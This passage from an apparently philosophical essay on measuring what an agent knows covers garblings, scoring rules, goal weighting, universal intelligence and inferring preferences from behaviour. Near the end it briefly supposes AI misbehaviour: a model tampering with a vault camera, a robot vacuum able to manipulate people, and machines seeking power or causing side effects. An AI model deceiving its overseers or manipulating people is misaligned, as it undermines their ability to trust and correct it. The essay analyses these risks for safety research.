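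They prove that if B is a weighted garbling of A with size β, then A's information is worth at least 1/β times as much as B's in every decision problem, and that no higher fraction holds for all of them. The hesitant guide's advice is therefore always worth at least two-thirds of the steady guide's. The casual prospector gains 0.2 over guessing from the hesitant guide and 0.3 from the steady guide, a ratio of exactly two-thirds. The steady guide's advice has no such guaranteed minimum relative to the hesitant guide's, since it is worth nothing to the mining company.

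With only two states, we can easily rank two sources by comparing the most extreme beliefs each can produce. The hesitant guide can leave someone 90 per cent sure and the steady guide only 80 per cent sure, so the hesitant guide ranks higher. But this makes the ranking alone a poor measure of who knows more. A guide who is silent 999,999 times in a million and otherwise certain to be right ranks above one who always speaks and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, although her advice may be worth only about a millionth as much. The size of the weighted garbling would show this difference.

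The ranking makes more sense when people can consult a source repeatedly. Kim and Obara compare two sets of interview questions for job applicants who arrive one at a time. If there are enough applicants, the higher-ranked set leads to a better hire on average, because a patient employer can wait for the rare interview that identifies an excellent candidate with near certainty.

Repetition also lets us measure how much better one source is than another, which the Blackwell order doesn't do. Immorlica and colleagues compare two people who receive many reports about a yes-or-no question. Only one of them knows who each report came from. Leaving out the names is a garbling, so the person who knows them does at least as well whatever her goals. Suppose a tenth of the sources always tell the truth and the rest toss a coin. One report from a truthful source settles the question for someone who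 knows the source. For someone who doesn't, each report has a 55 per cent chance of being right, so she has to look for a slight majority.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that more reports can make up for not knowing the sources. If the average source is at least a distance ε from being useless, a person who doesn't know the sources needs at most a constant multiple of 1/ε times as many reports to be at least as well informed, for every decision problem, as a person who does. The proof assumes that no source is wrong more often than it is right. Otherwise, sources that are reliably wrong could cancel out sources that are reliably right, and no number of anonymous reports would help.

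### Whose conclusions to adopt

The orders discussed so far assume that we know how often each source is right in each state. In 2023 Demski suggested a comparison that starts instead from an observer with beliefs of her own. The observer endorses an expert's beliefs on some topic if learning the expert's opinion would lead her to adopt it:

observer's probability for X, given that the expert's probability for X is p = p

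Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. If Bob then looks at the coin and Alice doesn't, she will endorse his belief about how it landed. She only has to think that his opinion takes account of everything she knows about the coin and more, not that he is infallible.

Demski extends this to choices. For a given goal, Alice endorses Bob's choice if she would make the same choice herself after learning what he chose. She trusts Carol more than Bob if she would follow Carol's choice even when she also knew Bob's, but would not always follow Bob's when she also knew Carol's. Demski expected, but had not checked, that this comparison is transitive, meaning that someone who trusts Carol more than Bob and Bob more than Dan must trust Carol more than Dan.

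A commenter found a counterexample. The goal is to guess how a fair coin has landed. Carol and Bob both look at the coin, but Carol guesses wrong one time in a hundred and Bob one time in four. Dan says "one" if Carol has made a mistake and "zero" if she hasn't. If Alice hears Bob and Dan, she follows Bob, because she can't learn anything about the coin from Dan's answer. If she hears Carol and Bob, she follows Carol, who is wrong less often. But if she hears Carol and Dan, and Dan says "one", she guesses the opposite of what Carol says. So she ranks Carol above Bob and Bob above Dan, but she doesn't always follow Carol over Dan.

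The Blackwell order is always transitive, because a garbling of a garbling is a garbling. In this example, it ranks Carol first, Bob second and Dan last, based on what each one's answer reveals about the coin on its own. Dan's answer is useless alone, but together with Carol's it is enough to be certain about the coin. How useful someone's knowledge is can therefore depend on what else the user knows, even when the goal stays the same.

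Another commenter thought the notion Demski wanted was closer to what philosophers call total trust. Alice totally trusts Bob if she would let him make all her decisions, provided she was certain he shared her basic preferences. This comes closer to the every-goal account because it covers every decision and not just one, and it is about as hard to satisfy. For example, on a clear morning Alice would not totally trust a geologist who knew what was in every hill in the county but had not seen which road was open.

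## Which goals should count, and how much

To rank the agents that the every-goal account leaves unranked, we have to weight some goals more heavily than others. The choice of weights matters even if the only question is whether one hill holds ore.

### From goals to scoring rules

Some goals depend on a single fact, such as whether the east hill holds the ore, and offer only two options. A company with a licence to dig in the east hill can leave it alone and get 0, or dig and gain 1 if the ore is there but lose 9 if it isn't. Digging breaks even on average at a confidence of 90 per cent, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the company should dig only if it is more confident than that. A company that would lose only 1 should dig if its confidence is above 50 per cent. Each of these goals has a threshold, and the best choice depends only on whether the agent's confidence is above or below it.

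Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, puts such goals into a common form by rescaling the losses from mistakes. The cautious company misses a gain of 1 if it wrongly leaves the hill alone and loses 9 if it wrongly digs. Dividing both by their sum, 10, gives 0.1 and 0.9. In general, for a goal with threshold q, the rescaled loss from a mistake is 1 − q if the fact is true and q if it is false. The original sum measures the stakes.

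Suppose we now spread weight over goals with many different thresholds. Let m(q) be the weight at threshold q multiplied by the average stakes of the goals there. If the fact is true, an agent with confidence x wrongly holds back at every goal whose threshold is above x. If the fact is false, it wrongly goes ahead at every goal whose threshold is below x. Its total losses are:

penalty if the fact is true = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, for q from x to 1

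penalty if the fact is false = ∫ q m(q) dq, for q from 0 to x

The statistician M. J. Schervish proved in 1989 that these two formulas always make up a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule penalises a stated probability according to how far it lay from the truth, and it is proper if nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating a probability other than her own. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident cannot expect to gain by stating 80 per cent, because we would then count her as going ahead at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, where by her own estimate she should hold back. Schervish also proved that, apart from a few uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule corresponds to some weighting of thresholds.

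If m(q) is 2 for every threshold, the penalties are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. If m(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), the first integral becomes ∫ (1/q) dq and the penalties are −ln x and −ln(1 − x). This is the log score, which Xu and colleagues use for usable information, except that they measure it in bits.

Shannon's mutual information is the average amount by which a source reduces the log score of someone who draws the right conclusions from it. It is therefore also an average over goals, with much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than on those in the middle. Anyone who measures knowledge in bits has in effect chosen these weights, although the information account seemed to avoid choosing any.

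### Two sources that change places

Suppose the east hill has a 50 per cent chance of holding the ore, and we can pay for either a survey or a borehole. The survey always leaves us with a confidence of 0.85 or 0.15 that the ore is there. The borehole settles the question 45 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves our confidence at 0.5.

The expected Brier penalty is 0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.1275 with the survey and 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375 with the borehole, so the survey is better. The expected log penalty is 0.423 with the survey and 0.55 × 0.693 = 0.381 with the borehole, which makes the borehole better. The table adds the spherical score, a third proper rule, which gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5.

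| Scoring rule | No information | Survey | Borehole | Reduction from survey | Reduction from borehole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.293 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 53% | 45% |
| Brier | 0.250 | 0.1275 | 0.1375 | 49% | 45% |
| Log | 0.693 | 0.423 | 0.381 | 39% | 45% |

The borehole's reduction is the same in every row because, for any goal, it is worth 45 per cent of what certainty would be worth. The survey's reduction varies with the goal. It is worth nothing to the cautious company, whose threshold is 0.9, because it never makes anyone more than 85 per cent confident, but that company would dig if the borehole struck ore. The survey is better for thresholds between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the borehole is better for all the others.

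Levinstein gives a similar reversal in which Alice wants to know whether her baseball team will win. Finding out who is pitching would move her confidence from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. Another source would reveal the winner one time in five and otherwise give her no relevant information. Finding out who is pitching is worth more under the Brier score, while the other source is worth slightly more under the log score. These disagreements arise only for pairs of sources that the Blackwell order leaves unranked.

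There is more than one way to weight all thresholds equally, so deciding to do so doesn't settle how much each one counts. The Brier score spreads weight evenly over thresholds expressed as probabilities. We could instead express them as odds, so that a threshold of 0.9 becomes 9 to 1, and give each doubling of the odds the same weight. Thresholds between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 would then count as much in total as those between 8 to 1 and 16 to 1. This gives exactly the log score. The two weightings lead to different conclusions about the survey and the borehole.

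### The problem of scale

Before we can average over goals, we have to put their utilities on a common scale, which means deciding how much success at one is worth compared with success at another.

In the earlier comparison between Alice in the fog and her double on a clear morning, the double leads by 0.95 to 0.82 when the ore goal has a weight of 0.1. Suppose we now score reaching the ore as 10 instead of 1. The averages become:

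double = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

Alice = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.72

Alice is now ahead, although neither woman has learned anything and the weights haven't changed. Schervish's m(q) also depends on the stakes. It is a goal's weight multiplied by its stakes, so doubling either has the same effect.

*Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2019) describes decision theory's standard way to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Suppose we offer someone who prefers oranges to apples a choice between two gambles. The first is a coin toss that gives her either an orange or an apple. The second gives her a five-in-six chance of an orange and otherwise nothing. If she likes oranges only slightly more, she should take the coin toss, but if she likes them much more, she may accept the risk of getting nothing. By varying the chances, we can work out how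 large the difference is for her.

This method needs a single person who cares about both goals. The averaging account uses two hypothetical Alices, one who wants only to deliver parcels and one who wants only ore, and neither one's choices would show how much the other's success should count. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare how much two people gain from a policy.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler criticize philosophers who score beliefs numerically but want the scores to be independent of anyone's preferences. They argue that the scores can't be independent in this way, because the theorems that turn comparisons into numbers rely on features of a person's preferences. The averaging account has the same problem if it is meant to measure knowledge independently of what anybody wants. Levinstein's approach avoids the problem by taking the stakes from one person's preferences.

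We could instead fix the scale by a rule. The simplest rule gives each goal's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. Certainty about the ore is worth 1 to the mining company described earlier, which gains 1 by digging in the right hill, loses 9 by digging in the wrong one and gets 0 by staying at home. After rescaling, these outcomes are worth 1, 0 and 0.9, so certainty is worth only 0.1 to the company. It is worth 0.5 to the casual prospector. The company's goal therefore counts for less than the prospector's because of a large loss that the company would avoid even without any information.

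Another rule divides the gain on each goal by what certainty would be worth for that goal, as we did earlier to express Alice's knowledge of the ore as a percentage. This can also change the ranking. The Brier score weights thresholds evenly and keeps the stakes equal, and on that basis the survey scores 49 per cent and ranks above the borehole. If we change only the scale, dividing at each threshold separately before averaging evenly over thresholds, the survey scores 34 per cent and the borehole 45.

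Mutual information can't be an average over a distribution of goals whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1. The average loss over such goals is at most 1, but the log penalty for being certain of something false is infinite. To match that penalty, the stakes would have to grow without limit as thresholds approached 0 or 1.

Ordinary life does not seem to be like that. Levinstein considers the chance that your house will burn down in the next year. It matters a good deal whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because that affects how much insurance is worth buying. But almost nothing anyone does depends on whether it is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The log score suits the first comparison better than the second.

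### Random goals

One way to avoid favouring particular goals is to choose them at random. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this to measure power, giving each possible state of the world an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states gets the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so it has more power. Since all the rewards come from the same range, no goal has larger units than another, although some happen to have larger differences between their rewards.

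To apply this to knowledge, suppose Alice and her double can each go east or west, and the ore may be in either hill. This gives four possible outcomes, each with a random reward. Alice knows where the ore is, so she knows which two outcomes are available and can choose the better one. Her average reward is 2/3, or 40/60. The double doesn't know where the ore is, so the expected reward in each direction is the average of two random rewards. Choosing the better direction yields 37/60 on average. Knowing where the ore is therefore adds 3/60, or 0.05.

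So Alice counts as knowing more than her double, as she should. But the calculation would work the same way for facts that have nothing to do with ore. If the unknown fact were whether a certain pebble was lying flat side up, and the four outcomes differed in that instead, knowing it would also be worth 0.05. Someone who had memorised the positions of a thousand pebbles could therefore score higher than a geologist who knew where all the county's minerals were.

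A more detailed description of the world also makes each fact less valuable. Suppose each of the four outcomes could occur with any of a hundred equally likely arrangements of pebbles, and neither woman knows which. Each outcome's expected reward is then an average of a hundred random numbers, so all four are close to 1/2, and it matters little which one Alice gets. Knowing the ore's location now adds only about 0.005 to the expected reward.

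Most random goals are about details like these. Turner and colleagues note that, in a version of Pac-Man with the usual rules, most reward functions do not resemble the game's actual score. This doesn't weaken their argument, because staying alive helps with most goals in the game. It matters more when measuring knowledge, because knowledge is often useful for only a narrow set of goals.

People don't usually value all facts equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes someone who values a true belief about fundamental physics ten times as much as one about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park. Choosing goals at random removes this preference, but the result still depends on which states we list. If whoever draws up the list leaves out pebbles, knowledge of pebbles is worth nothing.

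Levinstein discusses a related difficulty, which is that the fact a decision depends on varies with how finely we divide up the possibilities. Someone who would take an umbrella in ordinary rain but not in a drizzle is really betting on whether there will be more than a drizzle. Levinstein tentatively suggests using the finest division the person can think in. The measure would then depend on her concepts, though not on her desires.

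Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on the distribution over goals. If all the weight is on the goal of being in a dead-end state, that state has the most power. To deal with this, they take any distribution, consider all the ways of swapping which states get which rewards, and count how many of the resulting distributions give each state more power. If one state offers a copy of all the useful options that another does, it has more power than the other in at least as many of these distributions as it has less, whichever distribution they started from.

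We can use a similar vote to compare Alice in the fog with her double on a clear morning. Alice is ahead if the ore goal has more than 2/7 of the weight. Swapping the weights on the two goals changes the ore weight from w to 1 − w. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so Alice wins at least one of the two votes, and she wins both if w is between 2/7 and 5/7. By this test she knows more than her double for most distributions, and we don't have to choose w.

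The result assumes that the roads and the ore are interchangeable, so a world where people care mainly about ore should get the same weight as one where they care mainly about roads. Turner and colleagues point out that their own method weights every rearrangement equally, although some goals are more likely than others to be specified in practice. In a town with a thousand couriers and two prospectors, there is little reason to give both worlds equal weight.

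### Simple goals

Equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many goals, because any fixed weight above zero would add up to infinity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dealt with this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define an agent's intelligence as its average success across all environments that a computer could simulate. Each environment comes with its own rewards, so the average covers goals as well as surroundings. They give simpler environments more weight:

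universal intelligence = sum over environments of (2^−K × expected total reward)

Here K is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite. The maximum reward can still differ between environments, since one whose total reward never exceeds 0.01 also qualifies.

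Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do better on average if simple environments have more weight. Occam's razor gives an agent a reason to expect a simple world, but it less clearly supports caring about simple goals, which their formula also favours.

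If Alice's score came from such a formula, her ore goal would have some weight, because the formula gives weight to every goal that a program can describe. The difficulty is deciding how much weight it should have. If describing the ore goal takes one bit more than describing the parcel goal, it has half as much weight, or a third of the total, and Alice in the fog leads her double by 0.87 to 0.83. If it takes two bits more, it has a fifth of the total, and the double leads by 0.90 to 0.84.

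The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a short built-in command for finding ore could easily shorten a program by two bits. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little because a translator program can convert one language into another. Changing languages therefore adds at most the translator's length to any complexity, and they say this length is small for reasonable languages. But for the comparison between Alice and her double to hold in either language, the change in complexity would have to be less than about one bit.

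*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly an agent's measured intelligence can depend on the choice of language. In predicting a sequence of observations, that choice affects only a limited number of errors, but the measure of intelligence has no similar guarantee. AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, has the highest possible score when measured in the language it uses itself. In a different language, its score can be arbitrarily close to zero while another agent's is close to 1.

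The proof uses an environment that gives the agent a reward of 0 forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. We then choose a language in which this environment has such a short description that it gets almost all the weight. By a similar method, any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, and a defender could argue that nobody would use them, but researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they could simulate one another and proved that the method doesn't produce a stable ranking. Requiring a short translation into some reference language still leaves open which reference language to choose.

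They also prove that we can't avoid weights by asking which agent does at least as well in every environment. For any policy, some environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes anything else, so no policy does at least as well as another in all environments and better in some. The Blackwell order can rank some pairs because it compares the best that could be achieved with each source. If we want to measure what agents would actually do, the practical version of the averaging account needs weights.

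Simplicity may also be the wrong thing to favour in a measure of knowledge. Samuel Alexander objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Much of what people know is about particular places and people, which take many bits to specify. A program describing the goal of reaching the ore beyond Alice's town, for example, would have to pick out that town from all the possible ones. Such knowledge would count for very little compared with knowledge of arithmetic.

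Weighting goals by simplicity makes the measure independent of what anyone wants, but dependent on the language used to describe the goals. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this might be an advantage, because we could measure an agent's intelligence at chess by choosing a language in which chess environments are easy to describe. We could likewise measure geological knowledge with a language suited to geology, but then our interest in geology would determine the weights.

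### Goals and their opposites

Alexander and Hutter's main proposal is to give every goal the same weight as its opposite. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with another that is identical except that rewards and punishments are swapped. To make the two equally complex, they modify the programming language so that every program begins with a keyword for "positive" or "negative".

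Giving each goal the same weight as its opposite cancels out luck. Suppose someone always walks east, whatever she wants. If the ore is in the east, she does well at the goal of reaching it and equally badly at the goal of avoiding it, so her total is zero. Alexander and Hutter prove that any agent that ignores its rewards scores zero under such weights. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds a result in the other direction. If a weighted measure gives zero to every agent that would behave the same way if rewards and punishments were swapped, then it must give every agent and its reward-reversed counterpart opposite scores.

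The confused Alice, who misreads the red streams, goes west when she wants ore and east when she wants to avoid it. She fails at both goals, so her score is negative. Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign, because getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every one right. They quote Socrates, who argued that someone who knows the truth can lie every time, while an ignorant person who tries to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident. They regard the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid measures of different things. The signed score better fits how people ordinarily talk about knowledge, since it gives the confused Alice no credit.

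However, symmetry does not determine the rest of the weights. It requires that seeking ore count as much as avoiding it, and that delivering parcels count as much as failing to deliver them, but it doesn't set the weight of the ore goals relative to the parcel goals. It also doesn't help us choose between the survey and the borehole. Reversing the rewards of a two-option goal with a threshold of 0.9 swaps the options but leaves the threshold at 0.9. The Brier and log weightings both satisfy the symmetry requirement, so they can still rank the survey and the borehole differently.

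Symmetry doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It removes only the preference for rewards over punishments, and we have to combine it with some other weighting, which may depend on preferences or a choice of language.

### Tasks that may come up

The weights could instead reflect how likely each goal is to come up. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this idea to stop machines from doing unintended damage. They give the machine an additional reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that it might receive later. In the simplest version, as *Be Considerate* (2021) sets it out, each task pays 1 for reaching a certain state and 0 otherwise. The additional reward is proportional to:

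sum over tasks of (weight of the task × attainable utility of the task)

If the weights are the probabilities of the tasks, we can investigate them. Suppose the delivery firm often lends couriers to a mining company, and 30 per cent of the couriers' jobs on record involve finding ore. The weight on the ore goal is then 0.3, a little over two-sevenths, so Alice in the fog knows slightly more than her double on a clear morning. If the firm loses the mining contract, the weight falls and her double knows more. It is odd that a contract neither woman has heard of could change which of them knows more, though it would certainly change which of them the firm should want to employ.

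Krakovna and colleagues also leave out tasks that would not be achievable by default, for example if the machine did nothing. Without this filter, a machine might interfere with other people's actions to keep those tasks achievable. In simulated worlds, their method avoided this interference and prevented side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions did. A measure of knowledge would need a different filter. An agent that doesn't know a safe's combination is unlikely to open it, so a rule that dropped tasks an ignorant agent would fail could drop the task that shows who knows the combination.

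Weights of this kind depend on people's preferences, because the tasks that come up are the ones somebody wants done. But they don't depend on the preferences of the person measuring. Two observers with the firm's records could agree on the weight of 0.3 even if one thought mining was a waste of time.

Levinstein sets the weight m(q) to an agent's own probability of facing a decision with threshold q, multiplied by what she expects to be at stake in it. For example, most decisions about rain depend on whether rain is more likely than not, so the weight for rain should be greatest near q = 1/2. Rain also counts more than whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because almost everybody will face decisions that depend on rain and almost nobody will face one that depends on the sand count.

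Levinstein keeps the agent's preferences fixed and varies only the decisions she may face. This is a good way for an agent to decide which evidence to gather, but it gives Alice little credit for noticing the streams. Her memory of them counts only to the extent that she expects the ore to affect something she already cares about, as it would if she met the toll-keeper.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that people's beliefs should pass a test under many different ways of valuing truth, and raises the question of why someone should care about failing by standards that are not her own. A similar question applies to judging Alice's beliefs by goals she does not have. She has no obvious reason to care how well her beliefs would serve a prospector. Somebody who wants to know about the ore and wonders whether to ask her does have a reason to care.

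### The goals of whoever is asking

The definition that the 2022 comment was meant to improve already lets Bob judge Alice's knowledge by his own goals. We can let anyone assessing an agent's knowledge do the same. The mine owner gives the ore goal most of the weight and concludes that Alice knows more than her double, while the postmaster gives it almost none and concludes the opposite. They don't really disagree, because each could accept the other's calculation.

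In the discussion of *ELK Thought Dump*, a commenter says that people use "knowledge" differently in different contexts, so a method of extracting knowledge from a machine has to work out which kind a person is asking for. Demski replies that this view, which philosophers call contextualism, correctly describes how people use the word. Demski thinks the important question for AI safety is which notion of knowledge is relevant to reducing the risk, and the answer isn't obvious.

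The questioner's goals can determine which probability thresholds matter, as well as which topics. The owner of the diamond in the vault might want to stop a plan if there were even a 1 per cent chance that it involved tampering with the camera. The owner needs to know whether the model's confidence in tampering is above or below 0.01, but not whether it is 0.5 or 0.8. The owner should therefore put nearly all the weight close to 0.01, which neither the Brier score nor the log score does.

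Sometimes the relevant goals are ones the questioner would hate to see anyone pursue. The owner of Flint's robot vacuum cleaner does not want to be manipulated, but to judge whether the machine is dangerous, the owner should ask how well it could manipulate people. A goal's weight should therefore reflect how much the questioner would want to know that the agent could achieve it, whether out of hope or fear.

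This choice openly makes the measure depend on somebody's preferences. It also handles the problem of scale better than the alternatives, because one person's preferences can determine how much success at each goal matters. The mine owner, for example, can choose between a chance of finding ore and a chance of getting a parcel delivered.

But people can give weight only to goals they have thought of. Before discovering that the vacuum cleaner had a model of human psychology, its owner would probably have asked how well it could find dirt, avoid stairs and return to its charger. Weights based on those concerns would have given the model a score of zero. Random or simple goals would have included some on which the model made a difference, though perhaps with so little weight that nobody would have noticed.

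## Whether an agent's goals can be changed without changing what it knows

Alice won't have most of the goals, however we weight them. To score her on the ore goal, we have to say what she would do if she wanted ore and were otherwise the same. This assumes that we could change what she wants without changing what she knows.

A reader of the original definition objected to this assumption. The commenter who proposed the definition had also suggested giving Alice's knowledge to the paperclip maximiser by brute force. We would alter the machine in every physically possible way, run each version in every possible environment, and keep those that did as well as the original everywhere and also outperformed Alice. The reader replied that this adds little, because the definition already requires us to know how to give Alice the machine's goals. The definition relies on a "magic goal/belief division",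 and a concrete procedure that uses the division doesn't explain it.

The commenter agreed, and said the problem would have been obvious to someone thinking about how to transfer knowledge between a bird and a dog. A swallow may know where the midges gather at dusk, but its brain probably has no separate part for goals that we could replace with a dog's. A swallow that wanted to bury bones would differ from other swallows in many other ways too.

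The reader who commented on Flint's essay on action met the same obstacle when trying to define knowledge with the example of a helmsman and a map. On that reader's definition, the helmsman uses the map's information about the coast if changing the map would change how he steers, and if he would reach his destination in far fewer circumstances without it. Seeing the coast for himself should also help him little if he has the map but a lot if he doesn't, which checks that the map helps by informing him about the coast and not in some other way. The reader got stuck on the case of a helmsman sailing somewhere else, because the definition allowed only small changes to the helmsman, and a new destination seemed to be a larger one.

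How much we must change an agent to change its goals depends on how the agent works. A thermostat has a dial for the target temperature and a thermometer for the room temperature, so we can turn the dial without affecting the reading. The frog that snaps at small black spots may not have separate parts like these. If a single connection from eye to tongue serves as both the belief "there is a fly" and the desire "I want flies", we can't replace the desire and keep the belief. A human helmsman is much more like the thermostat, since people often change their destinations and keep their knowledge of the coast.

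### Many minds behind the same actions

An agent's behaviour is not enough to separate its goals from its beliefs. In the chapter *Utility* of the textbook mentioned earlier, Schwarz points out that no pattern of behaviour can by itself conflict with the theory that people maximise expected utility, because we can always suppose that someone has a basic desire to behave in exactly that way. In practice, we rely on assumptions. We can safely assume, for example, that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are.

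In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined how much we can infer without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything else that affects her choices, including her biases. In these terms, giving Alice a new goal means keeping her planner and replacing her reward function.

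Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, we can choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. So even if we knew what someone would do in every situation, we could not rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

Suppose the ore is in the east hill, and all we know about a courier is that she takes the open road every morning. The table gives four descriptions of her that fit this behavior, and what each implies about how she would choose where to walk if she had the ore goal.

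| What she wants | How she chooses | With the ore goal |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels to arrive | Takes the best action, and has noticed the streams | Walks east |
| Parcels to arrive | Takes the best action, but has not noticed the streams | Picks a hill at random |
| Parcels not to arrive | Takes the worst action for her goal, and has noticed the streams | Walks west |
| Nothing | Takes the open road whatever her goal | Takes the open road |

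The descriptions match on every parcel she has delivered but differ completely on the ore. The first two are Alice and her double. The third courier has the opposite goal and is perfectly bad at pursuing it, so the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a greedy planner, which looks only at the reward for the next action. It fits any courier if we say she wants only to take the actions she takes. At the depot, this planner would have no preference between the hills if given the ore goal, because no single step from there reaches the ore.

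Watching the courier on more routes would not show which description is right, since we could extend each description to cover them. Preferring the simplest description, the usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the data, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity, as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But we can construct both the pair whose planner does the same thing whatever the reward and the greedy pair from the policy with very little extra code, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. Describing a courier who wants parcels not to arrive takes only two more minus signs than describing one who wants them to arrive.

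A realistic description of a person is probably longer than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but do not prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't infer someone's desires from their behaviour without "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. The paper cites an experiment in which participants disagreed about which of several choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

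This is a serious problem for working out from Alice's deliveries what she would do with another goal, but there may still be a fact about what she would do. An engineer who found the part of a machine that stores its goal could change the goal and watch what the machine does, without inferring anything from its earlier behaviour.

Even then, the engineer might add knowledge by accident. Suppose the engineer alters the double's brain and she sets off for the east hill, where the ore is. She may now want ore, or she may just want to walk east, in which case the engineer supplied the information about the ore. To prevent this, we have to choose the alteration without using the ore's location, then ask how the altered double would do if the ore were in the east hill and if it were in the west. If she only wants to walk east, she will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

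### Bets and the value of the prize

Economists and statisticians often use bets to separate beliefs from desires. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, with probabilities representing her beliefs. But those probabilities are unique only if we assume a prize is worth the same to her whichever way the facts turn out.

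Suppose fog hides the roads, and a courier is indifferent between two tickets. One pays £1 if the river road is open, and the other pays £4 if the ridge road is open. She may think the river road is 80 per cent likely to be open and value every pound equally:

0.8 × 1 × £1 = 0.2 × 1 × £4

Or she may think the roads are equally likely to be open, but value a pound four times as much when the river road is open, perhaps because there is a market along it:

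0.5 × 4 × £1 = 0.5 × 1 × £4

The two descriptions also agree about every other bet on the roads. In general, we can multiply the probability of any state of the world by a positive number and divide the value of prizes in that state by the same number without changing which bets the agent prefers. We then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Savage's conditions exclude someone who would rather have less money when the ridge road is open, but they allow someone who cares less about money then.

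Alice's indifference to where the ore is makes it easier to measure her beliefs about its location. If she values a delivered parcel equally whichever hill holds the ore, then bets on the location with parcels as prizes will reveal how confident she is. But this assumes something about her desires that the bets can't confirm.

### Changing the goal before or after learning

If we could give Alice a desire for ore, the timing would matter. If both couriers had wanted ore since childhood, the double would have paid attention to the colour of the streams, and both women would reach the right hill. If we gave them the desire only on the evening before the test, after all their rounds were finished, Alice would reach the right hill and the double would have to guess.

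| | Wanted ore from the start | Given the desire the evening before |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1 | 0.5 |

The early change shows that both women can find out about ore when they want to. A mining company might care about this when hiring, but it doesn't reveal what either woman already knows. Only the late change tests that. "What would Alice do if she wanted ore?" can refer to either change, so the averaging account has to specify the late one.

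Flint's "kidnap" test made a similar comparison, but it moved the agent to another environment instead of changing its goal. We can adapt it by taking the success an agent would have had if it had always had the goal, and subtracting its success when it is given the goal late. The difference is 0 for Alice and 0.5 for the double, who would have learned about the ore if she had been interested in it. A large difference here is a sign of ignorance, whereas in Flint's test it was a sign of knowledge.

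The test also has to end before the agent can learn much more. If the double has a week to look for ore, she will go and look at the streams. We can only limit the time a person has, but with a computer program we can save a copy at the moment of the change, cut off new observations and run the copy with the new goal.

Even if we change an agent's goals late, we can still count as knowledge something the agent had not worked out before the change. Alice might remember the red streams but realise that they are a sign of ore only when she starts to want some. Whether she already knew where the ore was depends on how much thinking time we allow, as in the earlier example where she had to work out a sum.

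### Why an indifferent agent may have nothing stored

If a person's goals changed only after they had finished learning, they would often know nothing useful for the new goals, because people tend not to learn things they have no use for. The economist Christopher Sims turned this into a theory in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), which considers decision-makers whose observations can affect their actions only through a channel with limited capacity, measured in Shannon's units. Such a person can't respond to everything, even when the information is freely available. Economists have used the theory to explain, for example, why prices and spending are slow to adjust to some kinds of news.

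In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set out, people can learn anything they like but have to pay for it in mental effort. They choose how their actions will depend on the facts so as to maximise:

expected utility − λ × (mutual information between their actions and the facts)

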